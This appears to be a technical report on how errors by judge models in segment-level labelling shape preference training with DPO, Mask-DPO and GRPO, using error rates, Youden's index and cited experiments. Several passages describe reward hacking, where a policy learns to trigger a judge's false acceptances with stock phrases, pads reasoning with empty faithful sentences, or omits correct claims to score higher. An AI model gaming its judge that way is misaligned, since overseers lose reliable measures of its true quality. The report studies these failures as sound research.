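# Judge model error and the limits it sets on fine-grained preference training

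## How a judge's segment labels train a model, and the ways they can be wrong

Fine-grained preference training adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. Another model, or less often a person, marks separate parts of the model's answers as good or bad, and further training makes the good parts more likely and the bad parts less likely. A part, or segment, may be a sentence, a factual claim, a step of reasoning or one criterion of a marking scheme (a rubric). The more common practice is to give each whole answer a single label or score. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. This report calls the model that does the marking the judge, though papers also call it an annotator, verifier, grader or reward model.

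Judges make mistakes, and the training procedure has no way to tell a mistaken label from a sound one.

### One false sentence in four

Suppose a user asks about the Eiffel Tower and the policy writes:

1. The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris.
2. Gustave Eiffel's company built it.
3. It opened to the public in 1899.
4. Its frame is wrought iron.

The third sentence is false, since the tower opened in 1889. A single label for the whole answer can only be partly right. If the judge fails any answer that contains an error, training makes the three true sentences less likely along with the false one. If the judge prefers this answer to a worse one, training makes the wrong date more likely along with the rest of the answer.

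Four sentence labels (pass, pass, fail, pass) avoid the problem if the judge gets them all right. A judge that labels each sentence correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only about 66% of the time. Each error does less damage than a wrong verdict on the whole answer because it covers less text, but it also targets a specific claim. If the judge passes the wrong date and fails the correct statement about wrought iron, it trains the policy to repeat the first and avoid the second.

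### From labels to updates

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced one of the two training methods that come up most often, known as DPO. It starts from a pair of answers to the same prompt, with a label for which is better. Call the preferred answer *w* and the other one *l*. Training then adjusts the policy to lower this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β·log[P(w)/P₀(w)] − β·log[P(l)/P₀(l)] )

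P(w) is the probability that the policy currently gives to answer *w*, and P₀(w) is the probability from a frozen reference copy, normally the policy before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the policy may drift from the frozen copy. Lowering the loss makes *w* more likely and *l* less likely, relative to their starting probabilities. The update is largest on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the opposite order to the label. So if a judge has swapped a pair that the policy ranks correctly, DPO makes a large update in the wrong direction.

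The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the text before it. Its logarithm is therefore a sum with one term per sentence, as *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows. Plain DPO treats the term for the 1899 sentence the same way as the terms for the true sentences. The masked loss in *Mask-DPO* uses sentence labels to leave some terms out of the sum.

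The other method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and needs no pairs. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the judge scores each of them, and the procedure turns each score *r* into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The update then raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of answers with negative ones. (The full method also caps the size of each step and penalises drift from a reference copy.)

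Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt, and only the first is good. A correct judge scores them 1, 0, 0, 0, which gives advantages of about +1.73 for the good answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If the judge passes the second answer by mistake, the scores become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages become +1, +1, −1, −1. Training then reinforces the bad second answer as strongly as the good one. It also reinforces the good answer over a third less than it would with a correct judge, and discourages the other two more. If the judge instead fails the good answer, all four scores are 0. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that the learning signal vanishes in any group with identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from this prompt.

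Plain GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step labels. It normalises the scores of all the steps in the group together, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. A wrong label on the last step therefore also affects the tokens in every earlier step. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses a hallucination detector to check each sentence of the reasoning and applies the reward to that sentence's own tokens, so the effect of a wrong label stays closer to the sentence it belongs to.

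### Two wrong verdicts and their confusing names

A judge that passes or fails each segment can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is passing a bad segment, and a false rejection is failing a good one. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" can mislead readers of this literature because two groups of researchers use them in opposite senses.

| Event | Name | In work on verifiers | In work on hallucination detectors |
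|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes a bad segment | False acceptance | False positive | False negative, or miss |
| Judge fails a good segment | False rejection | False negative | False positive, or false alarm |

What counts as a false positive depends on what the tool is meant to find. A verifier is meant to find correct work, so *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts. A detector is meant to find hallucinations. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025), which presents a detector for a consumer-law chatbot, gives the example of an email address flagged as invented although the user had typed it earlier in the conversation. The benchmark *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) also treats a hallucination as the positive case, but it allows a third verdict, "uncertain", and tallies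 it separately. Anyone who trains on a judge with that option has to decide what reward an "uncertain" verdict should earn.

### Youden's index

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad segments that the judge passes. The false rejection rate is the share of good segments that it fails. Youden's index, written J, combines the two:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

The statistician W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 for rating medical tests. A perfect judge has a J of 1, guessing gives 0, and a negative J means that bad segments pass more often than good ones. The judges in this table are hypothetical. The last column gives the share of labels each judge would get right if 90% of the segments were good.

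| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | J | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| Even-handed | 10% | 10% | 0.8 | 90% |
| Lenient | 40% | 5% | 0.55 | 91.5% |
| Strict | 5% | 40% | 0.55 | 63.5% |
| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 90% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Mostly backwards | 70% | 60% | −0.3 | 39% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of how useful a judge's labels are here. The judge that passes everything is as accurate as the even-handed one, even though its labels carry no information, and the lenient judge is more accurate than both.

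J does better because it measures the gap between the rate at which good segments pass (1 minus the false rejection rate) and the rate at which bad ones pass (the false acceptance rate). In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write the average verdict as the false acceptance rate plus J times the truth (1 for good, 0 for bad). Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, cancels the false acceptance rate and leaves the signal scaled by J. Dividing by the standard deviation introduces another factor. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use this to derive how J determines the speed and direction of learning.

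All of that assumes errors that depend only on whether the segment is good or bad.

### Where the errors fall

Such errors are random, as if the judge always reached the right verdict and then rolled a die to decide whether to report the opposite. Egashira and colleagues point out that the two error rates then stay constant throughout training. The policy cannot learn to trigger or avoid these errors, because nothing in the question or the answer predicts them.

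A patterned error, usually called "systematic" in the papers, recurs whenever the question or the output has some property. Suppose a judge has 1899 stored as the year the Eiffel Tower opened. It passes every sentence that gives 1899 and fails every sentence that gives the correct year, 1889. Its J over all questions might be a respectable 0.8, but on this question both error rates are 100% and J is −1. More samples just give the model the same wrong training signal. A blind spot is a kind of question or output on which the judge is usually wrong in the same direction.

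A judge might also pass any sentence beginning "According to official records". This is much worse than the mistaken date, which rewards a falsehood on only one question, because the policy can put the phrase in front of anything. Such an error is exploitable, meaning that the false acceptances follow a pattern the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi add the condition that the policy must produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. As the policy uses the phrase more often, the false acceptance rate rises, and a J measured before training no longer describes the judge. The policy's score from the judge goes up, while its true reward, the score a correct judge would give, may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers estimate the true reward with answer keys, human audits or a panel of stronger models.

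Patterned false rejections are less harmful when the policy can avoid them by changing only how it writes a correct answer. If a judge fails every date in Roman numerals, the policy can switch to ordinary digits and lose nothing. But if the judge fails the true date in any format, the policy can only write a false date or leave the date out to avoid the rejection.

Some exploits work even when the judge's verdicts are all correct. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* describes models that pad their reasoning with sentences that are faithful to the source but add nothing. The detector labels these sentences correctly, but it checks only for faithfulness. Whether this counts as judge error depends on what the designer meant to reward. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about a correct final answer that rests on flawed steps. Accepting it is a false acceptance only if the reward was supposed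 to cover the steps.

Real judges' errors are probably not very random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, observe that when one model labels data for another, the errors arise because certain inputs get the wrong label, not because an outside process scrambles the labels. A judge that samples its verdicts will add some chance variation, but the random-error model is still an idealisation for such a judge.

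### Where segment labels came from

People made the earliest of these labels, and in machine translation they made them to evaluate systems. In an annual competition for translation systems, professional translators mark each error in the top entrants' output and record its category and severity. The scoring deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) later trained a translation model directly on those marks in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*.

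*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to reinforcement learning for question answering. Workers marked spans of each answer that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and spans that were factually wrong or unverifiable, and they noted missing information for the answer as a whole. Two workers seldom agreed on an error's exact boundaries, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so the paper used the sentence as the unit for factual errors. Wu and colleagues did not train the policy on the human labels directly. They used the labels to train reward models, so this line of work relied on learned judges from the start. The factual reward model gave the policy +1 for each sentence it classed as free of error and −1 for each of the others.

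Segment labels more or less had to come from a model, because reinforcement learning needs labels for thousands of answers the policy has just written, and no team of human annotators can keep pace. Cost matters too, though the sources disagree about how much. Wu and colleagues paid about $1.65 per example for six minutes' work, the same as for comparing whole answers, and concluded that fine-grained labels cost no more. Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH-v2*, call the cost of sentence-by-sentence hallucination labels prohibitive. The two tasks differ, since Wu's workers checked short answers against passages already selected for them, while the labelling discussed in *ANAH-v2* means reading long documents. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes segment-level human preference data as difficult to obtain.

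Wu and colleagues closed by asking whether a model such as GPT-4 could replace the human labels. Gu, Ji and colleagues partly did this by training a judge on a small set of labels that people had checked. They had the judge label more text, trained a better judge on the enlarged set and repeated the process, growing the set from about 12,000 sentences to about 822,000. The judge produced several verdicts for each sentence, and the majority won. This voting removes random errors but not an error that the judge makes every time, which passes into the next judge's training data. Zhang and colleagues describe a more general weakness, that fine-grained reinforcement learning depends on an annotator model that can be difficult to develop.

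### Three meanings of "better than its judge"

A policy trained on a judge model's labels may share the judge's limits. *MARCH* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing hallucinations, lists "the reasoning ceilings of external verifiers" among the constraints on reinforcement learning of this type. This is too vague to test as a claim about what training can achieve, because a policy can be better than its judge in at least three senses.

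The weakest claim is that the policy's share of correct segments exceeds the judge's labelling accuracy. Suppose the judge labels 80% of sentences correctly and 90% of the policy's sentences are true. The policy has not exceeded a limit set by the judge, because labelling sentences and writing them are different tasks. A policy that answers easy questions could have reached 90% before the judge labelled anything.

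The policy may well do the task better than the judge model would, because checking an answer can be easier than writing one, especially when the judge has a reference document or an answer key and the policy does not. To test this, one can give both models the same questions and have a correct judge score their answers.

The strongest claim is that the policy is right on the items the judge gets wrong. For example, the judge marks the correct answer "1889" wrong every time, and the trained policy writes "1889" anyway. Lang and colleagues study a closely related effect they call pseudolabel correction, where a student model ends up more accurate than the labels that trained it. In their setting, student and teacher classify the same items, so a student with higher accuracy must be right on some items where the teacher is wrong. That inference doesn't hold for a policy and a judge, because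 the policy writes answers and the judge marks them. A high score in either of the weaker senses is therefore no evidence for the strongest claim.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong student models on labels from weak ones in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and described two possible outcomes. The student could imitate its supervisor, errors included, since that is what it is trained to do. Or it could learn the right answer despite wrong labels, because it already has most of the relevant knowledge from its initial training and the labels only need to draw it out. Lang and colleagues give a condition under which the student can correct its supervisor's errors. Roughly, each wrongly labelled item must have many similar neighbours with correct labels, and the student must tend to treat neighbours alike. It then cannot reproduce the mistake without also getting the neighbours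 wrong. The condition is easy to satisfy when mistakes are scattered, but hard when they come from a blind spot, because the neighbours then have wrong labels too.

A good final score is not enough to test the strongest claim. The test also requires correct labels from a source other than the judge, a list of the items the judge gets wrong, and the policy's answers to those items from before training. Without the earlier answers, there is no way to tell whether the policy learned to write "1889" during training or already did so.

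## Sentence labels for factual claims: Mask-DPO

In *Mask-DPO*, the judge's labels determine only which two answers form a pair and which sentences of those answers the loss leaves out. This makes it a good first case, because each kind of label error can be traced to its effect on the policy.

### Two masks

To build the pairs, Gu and colleagues took 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics, and had the policy write 32 answers to each question. The judge labelled every sentence. The answer with the highest share of accepted sentences became the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest share became the dispreferred one.

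The masked loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with a shorter sum for each answer:

loss = −log σ( β·M(w) − β·M(l) )

M(w) = sum of log[P(s)/P₀(s)] over the sentences *s* of *w* that the judge accepted

M(l) = sum of log[P(s)/P₀(s)] over the sentences *s* of *l* that the judge rejected

As before, *w* is the preferred answer and *l* is the other one. P(s) is the probability of sentence *s* given the text before it.

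The mask on the preferred answer drops the sentences that the judge rejected, so a falsehood does not become more likely just because it appeared in the better answer. The mask on the dispreferred answer drops the sentences that the judge accepted, which protects true statements in a bad answer. Masked sentences stay in the text, and later sentences still depend on them. If the Eiffel Tower answer were the preferred one, training would not directly update on the wrong date, but it would still make "Its frame is wrought iron" more likely to follow that date.

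### The judge and its document

The judge is ANAH-v2, a 7-billion-parameter model built earlier by much the same team. It first checks whether a sentence contains a checkable fact. If it does, the model copies out the relevant passages from a reference document and compares the sentence with them. Each sentence gets one of four labels. Mask-DPO treats "No Facts" and "No Hallucination" as true, and "Contradictory" and "Unverifiable" as false.

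Most of the judge's advantage over the policy seems to come from reading a document while the policy answers from memory. In *ANAH*, Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested a 20-billion-parameter predecessor of the judge and found that its accuracy fell from about 81% to about 60% without the document.

The same paper supplied the first set of labels, which GPT-4 drafted and human annotators corrected. The rounds of self-labelling that followed raised accuracy on held-out sentences from 84.9% to 88.2% and then to 89.6%, compared with 87.0% for GPT-4. These figures are less reliable than they look, because Gu and colleagues mention in *ANAH-v2* that the annotators tended to leave the drafts alone. GPT-4's 87.0% therefore measures its agreement with a corrected version of its own labels, and any mistake the annotators missed counts as the right answer for every judge. *Verifying the Verifiers*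 (2025) found that wrong and ambiguous labels in such benchmarks can substantially change how fact-checking models rank.

The accuracy also depends on the test. ANAH-v2 scored 81.5% on HaluEval, an English benchmark, and 94.4% on HalluQA, a Chinese one. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so it does not carry over to other settings. None of the three accuracy figures, including the one from ANAH-v2's own test set, was measured on sentences by Llama 3.1, the model that Mask-DPO trained. In a reinforcement learning study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, judges at or below 81% accuracy made the policy worse, and judges at or above 92% improved it. ANAH-v2's accuracy lies between those two levels on HaluEval and on its own test set, and above both on HalluQA.

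Accuracy does not separate the two error rates either. Ji and colleagues published the full counts for their 20-billion-parameter judge, and these give the rates directly:

| Correct label | Sentences | Accepted | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, or no fact | 917 | 827 | 90 | 10% false rejection |
| Contradicts the document | 181 | 49 | 132 | 27% false acceptance |
| Not in the document | 465 | 92 | 373 | 20% false acceptance |

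Overall, the judge accepted 22% of false sentences, for a J of 0.68. A faster version that output labels without supporting passages accepted 37% and had a J of about 0.52. ANAH-v2 is more accurate than both, so at least one of its error rates is probably lower, but its accuracy alone does not show which.

Oddly, the judge missed outright contradictions more often than unsupported statements, perhaps because a sentence with one wrong detail looks a lot like the passage it contradicts.

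A sentence labeled "Unverifiable" may still be true, since, as Belikova and Rykov point out, a true statement can lack support in the given source. In *ANAH*, when a model answered English questions without a document, 33% of its sentences were unverifiable and 24% were contradictory. So more than half of the sentences treated as false were only unverifiable, and some of those were presumably true. Rejecting the true ones is an error if the aim is truth, but the measured error rates don't include it because the human annotators followed the same rule.

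Sentence labels are also fairly coarse, since a sentence with four correct claims and one wrong date counts as false. Gu and colleagues expect labels for clauses or phrases to work better. Later work gets span labels from probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input.

### The scores and who gave them

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One test set had 177 questions from the same source as the training questions, on topics that the policy had not trained on. The other asked for 183 biographies. ANAH-v2 scored the first set, so the same model labelled the training data and marked the exam. As a check, Gu and colleagues also used FActScore, an older method that splits an answer into short claims and looks each one up in Wikipedia. The scores are percentages of sentences or claims judged correct:

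| Model | ANAH questions, scored by ANAH-v2 | ANAH questions, scored by FActScore | Biographies, scored by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.4 | 21.9 | 40.5 |
| FactTune (DPO with FActScore labels) | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 |
| Plain DPO with ANAH-v2 labels | 68.4 | 23.4 | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 |

On the ANAH questions, both scorers rank the models in the same order, which is decent evidence that the improvement is real, but their estimates of its size differ widely. Training removed 66% of the false sentences as measured by ANAH-v2, and 13% of the incorrect claims per answer as measured by FActScore. Some of that difference may come from the scorers' different units and evidence, since FActScore rejected four in five of the untrained model's claims. But some may come from the policy learning what ANAH-v2 in particular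 accepts, and Gu and colleagues write that they cannot completely rule this out.

The biographies also contained fewer claims. Correct claims per answer fell from 16.8 to 12.2, and incorrect ones fell from 31.6 to 15.2. The policy became more reliable on biographies by leaving claims out, including correct ones. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on FActScore rewards consistently increases precision but reduces coverage.

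The "No Facts" label may add to the problem, because a sentence with no content counts as true. *Mask-DPO* shows answers from before and after training to one question, "What is a hei-tiki?" (a Māori pendant). The later answer drops two details that are in the reference document, that the pendant is greenstone and that women wore it. It says that the pendant's purpose "is not well-documented", although the document describes it as a fertility symbol. It also repeats the cultural significance several times and ends by hoping that this helps. This is only one example, but it is what one would expect from a policy rewarded for safe sentences.

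Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured something similar with reinforcement learning on the same Llama model. Rewarding only the share of supported claims raised it from 45.0% to 69.7%, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail raised the share to 74.5% and cut the preference rate to 36.9%, because the policy added true statements that were less relevant to the question, which can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes.

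*Mask-DPO* does not directly test how the judge's quality affects the policy. The closest evidence is its comparison of FactTune with plain DPO, which differ mainly in which judge's labels they used. Gu and colleagues conclude from it that the choice of judge clearly matters. But the gap is 11.6 points when ANAH-v2 does the scoring and only 0.8 points when FActScore does, and 0.8 points on 177 questions is weak evidence. The comparison also doesn't relate the result to an error rate. A better experiment would have used the three successive versions of ANAH-v2 to label the same answers, each at a known accuracy.

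### Four label errors, two of them harmful

What a wrong label does depends on which answer the sentence is in:

| Sentence and verdict | In the preferred answer | In the dispreferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| True, accepted | More likely (right) | Masked (right) |
| True, rejected | Masked (signal lost) | Less likely (wrong) |
| False, accepted | More likely (wrong) | Masked (signal lost) |
| False, rejected | Masked (right) | Less likely (right) |

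Mask-DPO trains the policy toward a false sentence if the judge accepts it in the preferred answer, and away from a true sentence if the judge rejects it in the dispreferred answer. The judge's other two possible errors only leave out a sentence that the policy could have learned from.

Suppose the preferred answer has 8 true sentences and 2 false ones, and the dispreferred answer has 4 true and 6 false. Suppose also that the judge accepts 15% of false sentences and rejects 10% of true ones, so its J is 0.75, slightly higher than the 20-billion-parameter judge's.

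In the preferred answer, the judge accepts on average 7.2 of the 8 true sentences and 0.3 of the 2 false ones. Training therefore makes 7.5 sentences more likely, of which 4% are false. In the dispreferred answer, the judge rejects 5.1 of the 6 false sentences and 0.4 of the 4 true ones. Training therefore makes 5.5 sentences less likely, of which 7% are true. Without masks, 20% of the sentences made more likely would be false, and 40% of those made less likely would be true. Over the whole pair, the masks cut the number of sentences trained in the wrong direction from 6 to 0.7, but they also exclude 1.7 sentences that would have been trained in the right direction.

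At the error rates Ji and colleagues measured, the shares that are wrong would be about 6% and 8%, so the result does not depend on an unusually accurate judge.

In general, let *a* be the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, and let an answer have T true and F false sentences. If the answer is preferred, the mask changes the ratio of wrongly to rightly directed sentences from F : T to aF : (1 − r)T. This lowers the ratio exactly when a is less than 1 − r, or equivalently when J = 1 − a − r is above zero. If the answer is dispreferred, the mask changes the ratio from T : F to rT : (1 − a)F, which is lower under the same condition. When J is zero, the mask drops true and false sentences at the same rate, so the ratio stays the same, and when J is negative, the ratio rises.

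This condition is easy to meet. A judge that accepts 50% of false sentences and rejects 45% of true ones has a J of 0.05. Its mask would lower the false share in the example's preferred answer from 20% to 18.5% and remove almost half the sentences.

Under masking, reducing false rejections can matter more than reducing false acceptances, because false acceptances do harm only in the preferred answer, which has few false sentences to begin with. In the example, the preferred answer has 2 false sentences and the dispreferred answer has 4 true ones, so cutting the false rejection rate by one point prevents twice as much wrong training as cutting the false acceptance rate by one point. *EAVer* (2026) presents a fact-checking model with optional extra training to make it pass fewer unsupported claims, on the grounds that catching these matters more than confirming supported ones. That priority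 makes sense for a tool that warns readers, but it doesn't suit masking in this example.

### Choosing the pair

The example takes the two answers as given, but they were selected because they had the highest and lowest judge scores out of 32. Selecting the extremes favors answers that the judge scored wrongly.

In an extreme case, all 32 answers are equally good, with 5 true and 5 false sentences each, and the judge makes independent errors at the same rates as before. About one in seven accepted sentences is false in an answer picked at random. But the top-scoring answer ranks first because the judge happened to accept more of its false sentences. On average, it has about 7.4 accepted sentences, of which 2.5 are false, or roughly one in three. Similarly, the bottom answer ranks last because the judge happened to reject more of its true sentences. Real answers differ in quality, so the true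 effect is smaller, but it always makes the labels in the chosen pair less accurate than the judge's average error rates suggest.

The same caution applies to another result in *Mask-DPO*. Gu and colleagues had ANAH-v2 pick the best of 256 answers to each question and then score that answer. The untrained model scored 81% and the trained one 94%, and they take the gap that remains even with 256 answers as a sign that training changed the model's internal knowledge. Using the same judge to pick and score the answers inflates both scores.

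The judge can also get the order of a pair wrong. In whole-answer training, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) swaps the two answers when factuality labels contradict their order. Masking limits the damage from a wrong order but does not correct it. If the judge misordered the two answers in the example, 20% of the sentences that training made more likely would be false, compared with 60% without masks, and 32% of those it made less likely would be true, compared with 80% without masks.

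In one variant, Gu and colleagues let the model read the reference document while it wrote the preferred answers. This should have made the answers more accurate, but the trained policy scored 39.4%, well below the 49.2% it started from. They suspect that the mismatch between prompts with and without the document caused the drop. Another possibility is that the document added facts to the preferred answers that the policy did not know, and so taught it to state things it could not recall. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (2024), which also trains a judge and builds preference pairs from its verdicts, leaves lesser-known facts out of the training data.

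### Errors that share a topic

The wrong shares of 4% and 7% are averages, so they would be the same whether the judge's errors were scattered over thousands of topics or concentrated on a few, but the effect on the policy would be very different. The judge in the earlier example always accepts 1899 as the Eiffel Tower's opening year and rejects 1889. With ANAH-v2, a mistake in the reference document could cause this. Answers with the false date would score higher, so they would be more likely to become the preferred ones. The masks would also keep training from penalizing the false date in dispreferred answers and from reinforcing the true date in preferred ones. When errors on a fact are scattered, correct labels in other pairs usually outweigh them, but this judge would never label the date correctly.

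The judges' errors seem to vary by subject. The 7-billion-parameter judge in *ANAH* was right on 84% of sentences about places but only 73% of sentences about events. The experiments with trivia questions show that false rejections can also bunch together.

Repeated wrong labels on one topic might also worsen the model's answers on neighbouring topics. Gu and colleagues split their training topics into two halves by how close they were to the test topics in the model's internal representation. Training on the nearer half gave a score of 73.4%, and training on the farther half gave 68.9%. They infer that correcting the model on one topic also improves its answers on neighbouring ones. If so, wrong labels could spread errors in the same way, but *Mask-DPO* does not test this.

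## Random errors: code rewards with verdicts flipped by chance

When errors are random, correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones, and the cleanest experiments on this use programming tasks. A policy writes a program, unit tests (short checks that the program returns the right output for a given input) decide whether it works, and the experimenters flip some of the verdicts at random. They set the rates of false passes and false failures themselves, and they can measure something close to the true reward by running the tests without the flips. In most of these experiments, each program gets a single verdict, so the results apply to wrong labels in general rather than specifically to labels on sentences or steps.

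### Filtering and retraining

Suppose a policy answers each question correctly 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 right ones and 4 wrong ones. If the policy then learns to imitate the accepted answers perfectly, it will be right 54 times out of 58, or 93% of the time. Filtering its new answers with the same judge and retraining again brings it to 99%, even though the judge is still 90% accurate.

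Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, here 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds go from 1.5 to 13.5 to 121.5. The ratio is above 1 whenever right answers pass more often than wrong ones, that is, whenever J is above zero. A judge that accepts 55% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones would also bring the policy to 99%, but only after 44 rounds.

The example only works if the policy has some chance of answering each question correctly. If it were always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, 93% of the accepted answers would still be right, but retraining on them would teach it nothing, because they would include no right answers to the questions it fails.

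The judge also has to make fresh errors in each round. If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, every wrong answer that passes the first round also passes the second, and the policy stays at 93%.

### Deriving the advantage gap

GRPO updates the policy slightly after each group of answers instead of retraining it on a filtered set. Rad and colleagues derive how J affects this process. For a single question, let *p* be the probability that the policy's answer is bad, *a* the judge's false acceptance rate and *f* its false rejection rate, so that J = 1 − a − f. The judge scores each answer 1 or 0.

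Good answers score 1 − f on average, and bad answers score a. The average over all answers is therefore

q = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p·a = (1 − f) − J·p

A score that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has the standard deviation

σ = √(q(1 − q))

GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives these average advantages:

good answers: (1 − f − q)/σ = J·p/σ

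bad answers: (a − q)/σ = −J·(1 − p)/σ

The gap between them is J/σ.

For the policy that is right 60% of the time and the judge with 10% error rates, p is 0.4, J is 0.8, q is 0.58 and σ is about 0.49. Good answers get an average advantage of +0.65 and bad ones −0.97, a gap of 1.62. A perfect judge would give a gap of 2.04, so this judge gives about 80% of the full signal.

Rad and colleagues then work out how the average update changes *p*. In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer, the result is

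rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) enters twice. The average change in the log-odds of a bad answer is proportional to it, because there is nothing to compare unless the policy produces both good and bad answers. A given change in log-odds also moves a probability less when the probability is already close to 0 or 1.

Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. When J is above zero, bad answers become rarer until they vanish. At zero, the policy only drifts randomly with sampling. Below zero, bad answers take over. The size of J affects only the speed, and Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a judge whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

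### The assumptions, and answers the policy never gives

The derivation assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of passing and every good answer the same chance of failing. It also treats each question separately, although in a real model an update on one question changes the answers to others. It describes the average effect of small updates, so it leaves out the chance variation in small groups, as well as any penalty for drifting from the original model. If the error rates change during training, the formula still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but the initial value of J no longer determines where training ends.

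A policy that never gives a right answer to a question cannot learn one, even from a perfect judge, because the rate of change is zero when p is exactly 1. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but learning is similarly limited in practice when right answers are very rare. If one answer in 10,000 is right and the policy writes eight answers each time it visits the question, a right answer turns up about once in 1,250 visits. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen reasoning the model already has but cannot reliably take it beyond that.

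### Flipped verdicts on Python problems

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program the model wrote against unit tests, flipped the outcomes at chosen rates, and trained for 1,410 steps with groups of eight answers and no drift penalty. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

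| J | False acceptance | False rejection | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes at about the point the theory predicts. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training, and Rad and colleagues leave the question open. At J = 0.7, the policy was still 2.2 points behind the cleanly trained one when training stopped.

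The collapse at J = −0.1 was faster than a value so close to zero would suggest. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because a policy that is getting worse may write longer answers, and answers that hit the length limit automatically score zero. This adds false rejections and lowers J further.

The two judges with a J of 0.3 also gave different results, and false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to their finding that late in training the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps when the judge makes no false rejections, and only in proportion to the number of steps in the other case. But the judge with no false rejections did worse, despite its faster rate.

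The formula for the gap gives a better explanation. Early on, about 87% of the policy's answers are bad. A judge whose only errors are false acceptances passes 74% of answers, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. A judge whose only errors are false rejections passes just 4%, so σ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. With groups of only eight answers, the two gaps are closer, at about 0.60 and 0.75, but the gap is still smaller with false acceptances. By the same formula, false rejections should do more harm than false acceptances once most of the policy's answers are good.

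### Where the noise sits

The same flip rate can do different amounts of damage depending on which verdicts flip together, as Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found on short Python problems. Each problem had three unit tests, the policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and the reward was the share of tests a program passed. Each test therefore worked much like one criterion in a rubric. The flip rate was 10% in every noisy condition, for a J of 0.8. The scores are the best average share of tests passed on 90 held-out problems:

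| Verdicts that flip together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests on all 16 programs | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test on all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests on one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| None (each verdict flips separately) | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Before training, the models scored 0.487 and 0.609. Three of Qwen3's four noisy results come from two runs each, and three of GLM4's four come from one run each, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between group-wide flips and the rest appears in both models.

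Part of the reason is that flipping a whole group turns every score r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. At a 10% flip rate, the policy gets the correct update 90% of the time and its exact opposite 10% of the time, so the average update is 80% of the correct one. Flips on single programs or tests instead disrupt the ranking within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation of the corrupted scores distorts the advantages further.

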